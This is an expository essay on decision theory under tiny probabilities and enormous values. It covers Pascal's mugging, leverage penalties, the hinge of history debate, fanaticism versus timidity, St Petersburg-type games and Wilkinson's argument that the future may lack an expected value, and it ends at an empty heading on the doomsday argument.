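A prior with a leverage penalty makes the probability of being able to affect N people fall in proportion to 1/N. The size of the stranger's promise then cancels out of the expected value, so he can't make his offer more attractive by adding more Knuth up-arrows to the number.

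Yudkowsky's later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) loosens the "sole power" condition. It allows up to ten people's decisions to share responsibility for an outcome, and up to ten such outcomes to largely determine how someone's life goes. The chance of being in such a position over N people is then at most 100/N, so the expected gain is at most 100c, which still doesn't depend on N.

Counting people leaves gaps. Commenters on the 2007 post pointed out that the stranger could threaten to create an unimaginably large factory farm of pigs, or to kill one giant mind that matters as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If the penalty comes from the chance that you might have been one of the victims, it is unclear whether it applies to pigs, and it certainly fails for a single victim. Bostrom's version has the same gap, because Pascal is the only beneficiary. Yudkowsky instead counts causal nodes, which are points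 in the network of causes and effects. Very few nodes in a finite network can have a unique influence over N others. This covers pigs, and it can cover Pascal too, since nearly all the days of an enormously long life would come after the mugging.

Another commenter objected that the stranger could promise to let his victims know that they are victims. You would then know that you aren't one of them, and a plain description-length prior gives you no grounds for reasoning as if you might have been. Hanson's repair therefore requires an additional rule for self-locating belief, and philosophers disagree about such rules. It also assumes a finite network. With infinitely many nodes, "one in N" has no clear meaning because the proportion depends on the order in which you count the nodes, just as the share of even numbers depends on the order in which you count the integers.

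Yudkowsky also found that a leverage penalty isn't enough without a complexity penalty. If c were 1, the stranger would be offering one expected life for five dollars, about 600 times better than the public health programmes in Tarsney's comparison. The complexity penalty makes c small. It is also needed because there are infinitely many possible promises, and if each were worth one expected life, their total would be infinite.

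### Pascal's Muggle

In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger promises to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the listener replies that the probability of this is about one in a googolplex. The sky then tears open, revealing the stranger at a console with a button that will save everyone. The listener still refuses, because the evidence isn't strong enough to overcome such a low probability. The title refers to the Muggles in the Harry Potter books, people without magic who usually fail to notice it.

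By the listener's own prior, he is right. Evidence is worth one bit if it doubles the odds of a hypothesis, ten bits if it multiplies them by 1,024, and so on. Bringing a prior of 1/N up to roughly even odds therefore takes about log₂ N bits:

| People affected | Prior | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A billion | 10⁻⁹ | 30 |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166 |
| A googol | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| A googolplex | One in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

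Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit per second after early processing. Over a century this comes to roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, 85 orders of magnitude below the figure in the last row, and much of that data would carry no evidence about the stranger. The listener's neurons could also always have rearranged themselves at random and produced a false experience of the sky opening. The chance of this is tiny, but far greater than one in a googolplex, so no experience could ever convince him.

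A few days later, a colleague at the listener's physics institute discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Humanity could prevent those lives by destroying itself, so people alive today would have influence over all of them. The listener concludes that the equations must be false. This is a more serious problem than the one in the alley, since he is now rejecting ordinary physics because of what it would let people do.

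### Keeping the penalty and responding to evidence

The listener's mistake is to ignore the offer because its probability is very small, without multiplying that probability by the number of lives promised. Suppose the open sky is L times more likely if the stranger is telling the truth than if he is lying. Ignoring c for now, seeing it raises the probability that he is telling the truth from 1/N to about L/N, so the expected number of lives saved becomes L/N × N = L. If L is a billion, paying five dollars saves a billion lives in expectation, even though the stranger is still almost certainly lying. The expected number would be the same if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3.

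This works only because the penalty is exactly proportional to 1/N, which makes the decision depend on the evidence alone. If the prior were 1/Nᵃ for some other exponent a, the expected gain after the evidence would be L × N¹⁻ᵃ. If a is less than 1, this gain grows with N, and the stranger wins by naming a larger number. If a is greater than 1, it shrinks towards zero as N grows, and no evidence a human could receive would justify paying for a large enough promise.

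Bringing c back makes the result more sensible. If the story has a complexity of 100 bits, c is about 10⁻³⁰, and evidence favoring the story by a billion to one raises the expected gain to only about 10⁻²¹ lives. The listener should pay once he has roughly enough evidence to overcome the ordinary improbability of magic, regardless of how many people the stranger promises to save.

Yudkowsky admits in *Pascal's Muggle* that he finds this reasoning suspicious. Someone who follows it hands over the money under a blazing sky while still insisting that the chance of doing any good is about a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3. He thinks he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. A well-calibrated person should almost never see strong evidence for something they had assigned a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so someone who does has probably misjudged either the evidence or the prior.

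The stranger replies that if seeing the sky open would make you take him seriously, and no human experience can have a likelihood ratio above some maximum, then your present probability for his story must already be at least one divided by that maximum. That is far more than 1/3↑↑↑3, so he concludes that you should pay now, without waiting for the sky to open.

Yudkowsky admits that his refusal is incoherent by the standards of probability theory, but he thinks this is acceptable for someone who isn't logically omniscient. He compares it to learning mathematics, where you might give a theorem a 50 per cent probability, then see a lemma that obviously implies it and give a 90 per cent probability that both are true. A coherent reasoner would never consider a conjunction more likely than one of its parts, but you have only now seen what your axioms imply. Similarly, seeing the sky open could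 lead you to realise that you had misjudged what your assumptions imply about the stranger, while merely imagining it would not.

This is a plausible account of how a sensible person would behave, but it gives no rule for how surprising something has to be before one revises the prior instead of updating in the usual way. Yudkowsky calls that part underspecified and the whole problem wide open.

### Existential risk and the evidence of one's senses

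The leverage penalty need not defeat the astronomical waste argument. If people alive today can affect 10⁵⁰ future lives, the penalty suggests a prior probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰ of being one of those people, but overcoming that prior takes only about 166 bits of evidence.

In a larger case, Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that the hundred billion people who have lived on Earth are jointly responsible for whether this happens. With his allowance for up to ten such decisions, the prior is about 10¹² / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. At a megabit per second, the brain receives that much data in less than a thousandth of a second. Only about 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries belong to people on the early Earth, so if you see an ordinary room and remember an ordinary human life, you have overwhelming evidence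 that you are one of those people.

Being important among Earthlings adds comparatively little improbability. If 10,000 of those hundred billion people make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies, the added factor is one in ten million, or about 23 bits. Yudkowsky objects to people who accept a tiny prior at face value and then dismiss every piece of evidence on the grounds that they might be deluded. By the same reasoning, they should doubt that they live on Earth before space settlement.

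He allows for the possibility that future civilisations will run so many simulations of their ancestors that experiences like yours occur 10²⁰ times in simulations for each time in the original history. Your expected influence would then be 10²⁰ times smaller, but with stakes of 10⁸⁰, it could still be enormous.

However, the 226 bits are evidence that you live in the early twenty-first century, not that people in this period control the future. Two worlds could each have 10⁸⁰ life-centuries ahead of them, with people alive now deciding what happens to those lives in one world and people living a million years from now deciding in the other. Your room looks the same in both, so seeing it can't change their relative probability. You need a prior about which generations have the most influence, along with arguments about technology and politics, to choose between these worlds. Such arguments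 are far less reliable than the evidence that you are on Earth.

Trying to prevent an unlikely disaster doesn't always mean giving in to a Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of asteroid defence. The chance of a devastating impact is minute, but the estimate is based on a record of past impacts, and astronomers have spent decades improving detection. The boundary is less clear in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), where a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. He claims no magical powers, so he can't be dismissed by disbelieving in magic. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it.

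### The most influential time in history

William MacAskill's *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) is about which generations have the most influence. He defines a time's influence by how much good a person can do with additional resources then, compared with other times. If civilisation lasts n centuries and we start with no reason to favour any of them, each has a 1/n chance of being the most influential. On Bostrom's figure of a billion years, n is ten million, so the prior probability that our century is the most influential is one in ten million.

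This is a leverage penalty that counts centuries instead of people. It is comparatively mild, at about 23 bits, but the evidence to offset it has to come from arguments about how history works. To offset it alone, such an argument would have to be ten million times more likely to look convincing if our century really is the most influential than if it isn't. MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual, because humanity still lives on one planet and the economy is growing at a rate that can't continue for even ten thousand years. But he doubts that this is enough. He also thinks influence has tended to increase as people have learned more. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would hardly have known how, and we may look just as ignorant to our successors. If so, a donor might do more good by investing the money for them to spend.

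MacAskill posted the first version of the argument on the EA Forum in 2019, and Toby Ord replied that its conclusion depends mostly on the uniform prior, which he considers the wrong one. Ord thinks a prior over a range with no fixed end should decline along the range instead of staying flat up to an arbitrary cut-off. Another reason to expect influence to come early is that extinction, or one set of values gaining permanent control, can happen only once, and either would leave later generations with little or nothing to decide.

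The probability that this century is decisive depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a decisive event of this kind has the same unknown chance of occurring in every century, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n centuries without the event, the probability that it occurs in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the probability for this century is about one in 3,000. Now suppose that arguments about technology multiply the odds for this century by 1,000. They would raise a prior of one in 3,000 to about 25 per cent, but a prior of one in ten million to only one in 10,000.

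Neither number is very reliable. If we count from the beginning of agriculture, about 100 centuries ago, Ord's kind of prior is about one in 100 before considering any argument about technology. But Ord is right that a uniform prior isn't neutral here, since it ignores the fact that an early catastrophe prevents later ones. His reasoning applies best to events that end the contest for influence, and less well to a future in which nothing irreversible happens for a long time and each generation has more power than the one before.

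The dispute also matters more for when to donate than for whether to care about the far future. To decide whether to spend now or invest, a donor needs to know how our influence compares with that of later generations. But to choose between existential risk and public health, the donor needs to know only whether our influence is large enough, which it could be even if this is only the thousandth most influential century.

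### The dogmatic solution

The dogmatic solution also rejects the mugging, but it simply adopts a prior on which vast promises are almost certainly false, rather than deriving a penalty from anyone's place in the world. Credence in a promise must fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Some versions give infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered an empirical basis for such a prior in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). We know from experience roughly how much good actions do. Suppose their values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that an action is worth X, with a standard error that is also X. Combining this estimate with the prior gives an expected value of X/(X² + 1). Once X exceeds 1, the expected value falls as the estimate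 grows, to about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and about 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000.

The drawback of a bell-curve prior is that it almost rules out exceptional actions. On this prior, it would take about 720,000 bits of evidence to make an action worth 1,000 as credible as one worth nothing. Yet people have occasionally done thousands of times more good than usual, for example by developing vaccines. A log-normal distribution, which Karnofsky also considers, makes such cases far more probable. But ordinary experience seems a poor guide to whether a stranger has powers from another universe, or whether humanity will settle the galaxy.

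Critics also object that we should decide what to believe before deciding what to do, whereas the dogmatist disbelieves the stranger because believing him would mean having to pay him. In the discussion below his 2007 post, Yudkowsky recalls that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The number of people this would kill was no reason to dismiss the possibility, because a physical event isn't less likely just because it would be worse.

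Hanson's penalty handles this case better than a penalty on bad outcomes does. It applies to the physicists' position, in which a few people have power over more than two billion. Being in that position is improbable by about 31 bits, but the physicists could easily get that much evidence that they are in it by looking around their laboratory. The penalty then gives them no further reason to doubt that the atmosphere might burn.

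Defenders of dogmatism reply that all learning from experience depends on assumptions that experience can't justify. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally likely at the start, the next toss still has a 50 per cent chance of being tails. To expect heads, we must begin by favouring simple patterns, and we accept that assumption because we couldn't manage without it. Perhaps we should accept a prior against vast influence for the same reason. The comparison has some force, but usefulness is a weak test of whether a prior is reasonable. A prior that favours simple patterns everywhere except in one arbitrary case would be nearly as useful, and nobody thinks that makes it reasonable.

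Another problem is overconfidence, since nobody could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and expect to be wrong only once. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that we can't raise the probability of every strange hypothesis to allow for human error, because the probabilities would then add up to more than 1. He is right about the total, but this doesn't determine which strange hypotheses deserve more weight. Russell (2022) applies the worry about error to the calculation itself in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. In his continuation of Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

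All of these defences depend on freedom to choose the prior. Hanson's penalty and the dogmatic prior do not help if a lottery is known to have a one in a googolplex chance of saving far more than a googolplex lives. Anyone who still wants to refuse the lottery must either limit how much value an outcome can have or ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

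## Long shots and expected values that do not exist

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every rule for ranking gambles with known odds has at least one of three features that most people would find hard to accept.

### The devil's trades

In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

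| Trades made | Happy years | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 23,000 | 10²³⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent on its own, since it offers ten times as many years for a tiny extra risk. But someone who makes all 50,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year and will almost certainly die that night.

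One response is to accept the whole series, and with it fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Another is timidity, the view that at some point a slight fall in probability matters more than any increase in the payoff. The only other response is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a big enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a finite number of trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and transitivity makes the last ticket better than the first.

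Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer every ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. But the devil could then charge this person a small fee for each trade up to the last ticket, and another to swap it back for the first. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this response, though they think it is fair to take it more seriously after seeing the drawbacks of the other two.

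### Limits on value

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on utility, the number that expected utility theory gives each outcome. The theory ranks options by their expected utility, and utility rises with value but need not rise in proportion to it. Without an upper limit, the theory is fanatical, because for any probability p there is a payoff with more than 1/p times the utility of the sure good.

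Suppose n happy years have a utility of n/(n + 1,000), which is 0.5 at 1,000 years and approaches 1 as n grows. Someone with this utility function accepts the devil's first six trades, which bring her to a million years with a probability of 99.4 per cent. She refuses the seventh because a million years already has a utility slightly above 0.999, and no number of additional years could make up for another fall of 0.1 per cent in the probability.

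Bounded utility also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the upper bound, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years, and the first bet is better.

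Bounding utility can even make long shots preferable. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was just as good in the past, but can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the records are true, utility is already near its upper bound and further benefits add almost nothing, so the second policy may have the higher expected utility.

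A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept, because it would mean that once there is enough suffering in the world, further years of suffering hardly matter.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to be timid is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a case where this is tempting, called Dyson's Wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might one day support an immense number of blissful lives. The chance that her donation to the research makes the difference is perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's version involves infinitely many lives, but even 10¹⁰¹ would give the research an expected value of ten lives.

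Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring tiny chances in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019. People often justify maximising expected value by saying that gains and losses average out over many choices. Monton objects that a person lives only once, and no life is long enough for a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to come up. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when people are choosing for themselves, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed. This is a good reply for a one-in-a-million gamble, since the world has millions of donors. For a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it requires a universe with vastly more decision-makers than anyone can observe, which Wilkinson considers plausible.

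He also distrusts the feeling that small probabilities don't matter. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Those judgments are plainly mistaken, so similar feelings about much smaller probabilities are weak evidence that we can ignore them. But the experiments show only that people ignore some risks they shouldn't, and it might still be right to ignore a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

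The rule is also hard to state. If a machine picks a random number between 0 and 1 and a person then lives for that many years, every exact lifespan has a probability of zero, but she can't ignore them all. Ten happy years could also unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas therefore reformulate the rule as tail discounting, which sets aside each option's very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small fixed probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties.

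Tail discounting avoids these problems, but its threshold is abrupt. An option that saves 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than one that saves a single life with a probability just above it. Tail discounting also doesn't remove every bet that looks fanatical. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any sure good.

Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a daily 1 in 100,000 chance of death will face a total risk of about 10 per cent over thirty years, so what she should do depends on whether she considers each day separately or all thirty years together. Donors have the same problem, since the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in Tarsney's low estimate is one gift's share of a percentage point. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that people can discount small probabilities to protect themselves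 from Pascal's mugging without giving up longtermism. That is plausible if the threshold for discounting applies to what donors achieve together, but a single donor then needs a reason to evaluate the combined effort instead of her own gift.

### The St Petersburg game

These problems make fanaticism look better, but it has its own, and the best known comes from the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ years of happy life. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds exactly one year to the expected value:

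2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A player who maximises expected value would give up any guaranteed number of years for one game, even though half of all games give two years and only about one in a thousand gives more than 1,024. With the bounded utility function above, the game is worth about nine and a half guaranteed years. Ignoring prizes with a probability below 1 in 100,000 instead makes it worth 16 years.

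Besides paying too much, the fanatic violates a very plausible principle, that if A is better than every possible outcome of B, then A is better than B. Suppose she holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game and could exchange it for a ticket to a separate one. Any prize her own game pays will be finite, and she would gladly give it up for the other ticket. She therefore prefers the other ticket to every possible outcome of her own, even though the two tickets are equally good.

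Beckstead and Thomas show that this doesn't depend on expected value. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A game that offers a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ, for every n, is then better than each of its prizes. Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to every finite good.

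Even people who reject fanaticism may have to act like fanatics if they are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose such a person maximises expected utility across moral theories as well as across outcomes, and always prefers an option that some theories favour and none oppose. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that her utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight for each. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small the weight. Someone 99.9 per cent confident in a bounded theory would therefore still be fanatical. She could avoid this by acting only on the theory she finds most probable, but then her doubts about that theory would not affect her choices.

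### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism causes worse problems than accepting it. For one, rankings can depend on how much is at stake. If we apply the utility function n/(n + 1,000) to lives instead of years, a 90 per cent chance of saving two lives beats saving one for sure, but saving a million for sure beats a 90 per cent chance of saving two million. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism must accept either this kind of reversal or an absurd sensitivity to tiny differences in probability.

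A more serious objection to bounded utility is that it may make what we should do now depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt. Derek Parfit and Jeff McMahan raised a similar objection to the view that we should maximise average well-being. Suppose the utility of a world is n/(n + 10), where n is the number of happy lives, in millions, that it will ever contain. We can add 10 million happy lives for certain, or take a 60 per cent chance of adding 30 million. The table shows how much each option raises expected utility.

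| Happy lives elsewhere | 10 million for certain | 60% chance of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 90 million in ancient Egypt | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The certain option is better if nobody else ever lived, but the gamble is better if 90 million Egyptians had happy lives, even though our choice does not affect them.

Counting only the difference one makes would leave out the Egyptians, but it can lead a group of donors to a worse result. Suppose 1,000 donors each face this choice, with independent gambles. If each donor considers only her own contribution, they all take the certain option and together add 10 billion lives. They would almost certainly have added about 18 billion if they had all gambled.

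Beckstead and Thomas extend the objection to every timid theory. In their example, a distant galaxy will contain n happy lives with probability p, whatever we do. We can create n lives here with a much smaller probability q, or a much larger number N with probability p. The table shows the total number of lives across the two galaxies if the gamble on N lives succeeds exactly when the distant lives exist.

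| Option | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create n lives here with probability q | n | n | 0 |
| Create N lives here with probability p | n + N | 0 | 0 |

In our own galaxy, the second option may offer a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better. But once we include the distant galaxy, choosing it also means accepting a slight drop in probability, from p + q to p, in exchange for a much larger total. A timid theory must reject some trade of this kind, so it must sometimes deny that the second option is better.

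### Background uncertainty

Wilkinson's last argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Nearly all decision theorists, including many who reject expected value, agree that the dominant option is better. On its own, this principle doesn't settle most choices. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. The first is more likely to save at least one life, but the second is more likely to save at least two, so neither dominates the other.

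Christian Tarsney showed that uncertainty about the rest of the world can settle such choices. Suppose we have a middle estimate of the total value elsewhere, and the chance that the true total differs from it by more than a given amount halves each time that amount grows by 1.4 million lives. For any target we set for the value of the whole world, saving one life makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the rest of the world falls short by at most one life. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and the shortfall is at most ten million lives.

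With so much uncertainty, a shortfall of up to ten million lives is at least 1.9 million times as likely as a shortfall of up to one life, whatever the target. So even though the gamble succeeds only once in a million times, it is almost twice as likely to make up the shortfall as saving one life for certain. Because this holds for every target, the gamble stochastically dominates saving the one life.

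Wilkinson supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists have studied less than Egypt. Someone might reject the gamble if she knew the facts about the Indus Valley, whatever they were, but stochastic dominance requires her to accept it while she doesn't know them. She can predict that after years of research she would no longer think the gamble better, whatever the research found, yet she has to take it now. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

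Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, notes that the same result can support a more permissive view, which Tarsney has advocated. On this view no particular utility function is mandatory, and an agent may rank gambles as she likes as long as she respects stochastic dominance. Because we are so uncertain about the rest of the universe, this requirement will often force her to choose the option with the higher expected value. But it would force her to give up a sure life for a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only if the uncertainty extended over something like 10¹⁰⁰ lives, so she may be free to turn down Dyson's Wager.

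This is an attractive compromise because it separates ordinary risks from extreme ones without an arbitrary threshold. Its drawback is that it requires very little when there is no background uncertainty. An agent could then permissibly save one life for certain instead of taking a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. It also doesn't fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism, since wide enough background uncertainty makes even very long shots compulsory. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy that intuition in full generality.

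### Russell's reply

The arguments about distant galaxies and the Indus Valley both assume that some facts about remote places shouldn't affect our choices. Russell shows that the general principles behind these arguments also create problems for fanatics.

We start with the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant prospect to both. Let W be a St Petersburg game that pays in happy lives. Let X and Y be games with the same odds as W but each prize one life smaller: a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W stochastically dominates both X and Y. By the principle, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

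But X and Y can depend on the same coin tosses as W, together with one extra toss:

| Extra coin | X, nearby | Y, far away | Total of X and Y | Total of two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2W − 1 | 2W | 2W |
| Tails | 2W − 1 | 1 | 2W | 2W |

Both games have the right odds. X, for example, gives one life whenever the extra coin lands heads, which is half the time. But the two totals are equal however the coins land, so neither pair can be better. If only the number of happy lives matters, stochastic dominance is incompatible with the principle. Anyone who keeps stochastic dominance must accept that distant prospects sometimes affect what we should do here, as opponents of fanaticism were criticised for doing.

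A more direct problem for the Indus Valley argument is that fanatics violate an assumption Wilkinson uses against their opponents. He assumes that if one option is no better than another whatever we might learn, then it is no better now. If the second of two separate St Petersburg games has slightly larger prizes, it stochastically dominates the first. But once we learn what the second game paid, its prize is finite, and a fanatic would prefer to play the first. Wilkinson's premises therefore can't all be true.

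Both contradictions require games with infinitely many possible prizes. If the principle about distant prospects covers only options with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism. Russell doubts that there is any independent reason for this restriction, since the idea that distant events are irrelevant seems to apply equally to every option. Another way to avoid the contradictions is to deny that extra lives in one galaxy can always make up for losses in another, perhaps because the value of each galaxy has a limit. This means rejecting fanaticism. Russell doesn't claim to know which side is right, and he finds every consistent position very strange.

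A fanatic might reply that games with infinitely many prizes never occur, so the restricted principle covers every decision anyone will face. Wilkinson's later work gives a reason to doubt this.

### Why the future may have no expected value

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) considers people who value lives equally no matter when they occur, add those values together, and maximise the expected total. He argues that they may be unable to compare any options, even if every possible future has finite value.

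The Pasadena game shows how this can happen. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms have a sum that approaches 0.69. If we take two gains for every loss, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, the sum approaches 1.04. We can get any other total by reordering the terms, and the rules of the game don't specify an order. The game therefore has no expected value, and a person who relies on expected value alone can't rank it above, below or equal to anything, including another copy of itself.

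Any positive chance of playing the Pasadena game leaves a gamble without an expected value, whatever its other possible outcomes. The chance that somebody will play such a game in the future could therefore, by itself, deprive every present option of an expected value. But we may know that nobody ever will, so Wilkinson offers a model of the distant future instead.

In the model, life spreads to settlements so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off all contact between them. A disaster in one then can't harm the others. In a simplified version, there is one settlement at first, and in each century every settlement has an equal chance of dying out or founding one more. The expected number of settlements is then one in every century. With probability 1, they all eventually die out, so the total number of centuries lived in all settlements is finite. But its expected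 value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. After 1,000 centuries, the chance that any settlement remains is about 1 in 500, but if any do, there are about 500 on average.

If life in the settlements were certain to be good, the future would resemble a St Petersburg game, with an infinite expected value. But life there might be miserable. Wilkinson first supposes that good and bad lives are equally likely. The expected value then combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss, so it is undefined. He models this future with what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probabilities of gains and losses are symmetrical around zero and fall off very slowly towards the extremes. If good lives are more likely than bad ones, the result is a skewed Aquila game, which has no expected value either.

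Settlements may not be able to spread forever, and some physical event might destroy all of them at once. Wilkinson replies that we can't be certain of either, and that any positive probability that the model is right is enough to leave the expected value undefined. That is hard to dispute, but it depends heavily on refusing to ignore small probabilities. If the total value of the future has a limit, however large, its expected value exists. The problem also never arises for someone who has bounded utility or ignores probabilities below some threshold.

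For everyone else, the consequences would be absurd. Saving a child today would be no better than not saving her, because neither option would have an expected value. The usual argument for strong longtermism would also fail, since nobody could say that reducing existential risk raises the expected value of the future.

### Extending expected value

Wilkinson tests several theories on five simplified choices that involve Aquila games. In the first, both options lead to the same future, as when someone chooses between breakfast cereals. In the others, the agent can save a life now, make distant lives more likely to be good, reduce the risk of extinction, or do several of these at once.

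A suitable utility function can handle all five by giving less weight to extreme gains and losses. Wilkinson notes that this would be a new argument for abandoning risk neutrality, so he looks for an extension of expected value that would preserve it.

Mark Colyvan first proposed Relative Expectation Theory for cases such as the Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game although both have an infinite expected value. The theory compares two options directly by matching their outcomes by rank, median with median and so on, and then taking the expected difference. If an option saves one extra life and leaves the future otherwise unchanged, the difference is one life at every rank, so that option is better. But reducing the risk of extinction replaces some chance of zero with some chance of an Aquila game, so the expected difference is undefined for the same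 reason as before.

Kenny Easwaran's Weak Expectation Theory gives a game a value if, over many plays, the average payoff becomes almost certain to be close to some number. That number is the game's value, and for the Pasadena game it is 0.69. The average payoff of an Aquila game never settles near any number, however many times one plays, so the theory can't compare the options in any of the five choices.

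Wilkinson thinks Invariant Value Theory may succeed. To value an option, we cut off its best and worst outcomes, removing the same small probability ε from each end, and calculate the expected value of what is left. If the result approaches a finite number as ε shrinks towards zero, that number is the option's value. An Aquila game with equal chances of good and bad gets a value of zero, because the two sides cancel at every step. Wilkinson combines this method with Colyvan's idea to cover all five choices, by cutting off the ends of the rank-by-rank differences.

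| Theory | Same future | Save a life now | Make distant lives better | Reduce extinction risk | Several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | no | no | no | no | no |
| Weak Expectation Theory | no | no | no | no | no |
| Relative Expectation Theory | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Invariant Value Theory, extended | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Yes" means the theory can compare the two options. Under Invariant Value Theory, reducing extinction risk is better if distant lives are more likely to be good than bad, and worse if they are more likely to be bad.

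If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and some third option should seemingly be better than a coin toss between B and that option, but on this theory it sometimes isn't. Cutting equally from both ends may also look arbitrary. In the Agnesi game, where value v has a probability density of 1/(π(1 + v²)), equal cuts give a value of zero, while cutting twice as much from the top as from the bottom gives −0.22. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetrical option a value equal to its midpoint, which anyone who is neutral about risk should want. He also accepts that even this theory might fail under more complicated models of the future, which would revive the case for sensitivity to risk.

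The theory's practical implication is more extreme than ordinary fanaticism, which still requires a larger payoff to compensate for a smaller probability. Suppose the distant future is a skewed Aquila game in which good lives are more likely than bad ones. On Wilkinson's theory, any increase in the chance of reaching that future outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. A reduction of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the risk of extinction would be better than saving everyone on Earth from malaria. If bad lives are more likely than good ones, the same reduction would do more harm than saving everyone from malaria would do good.

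## The presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument

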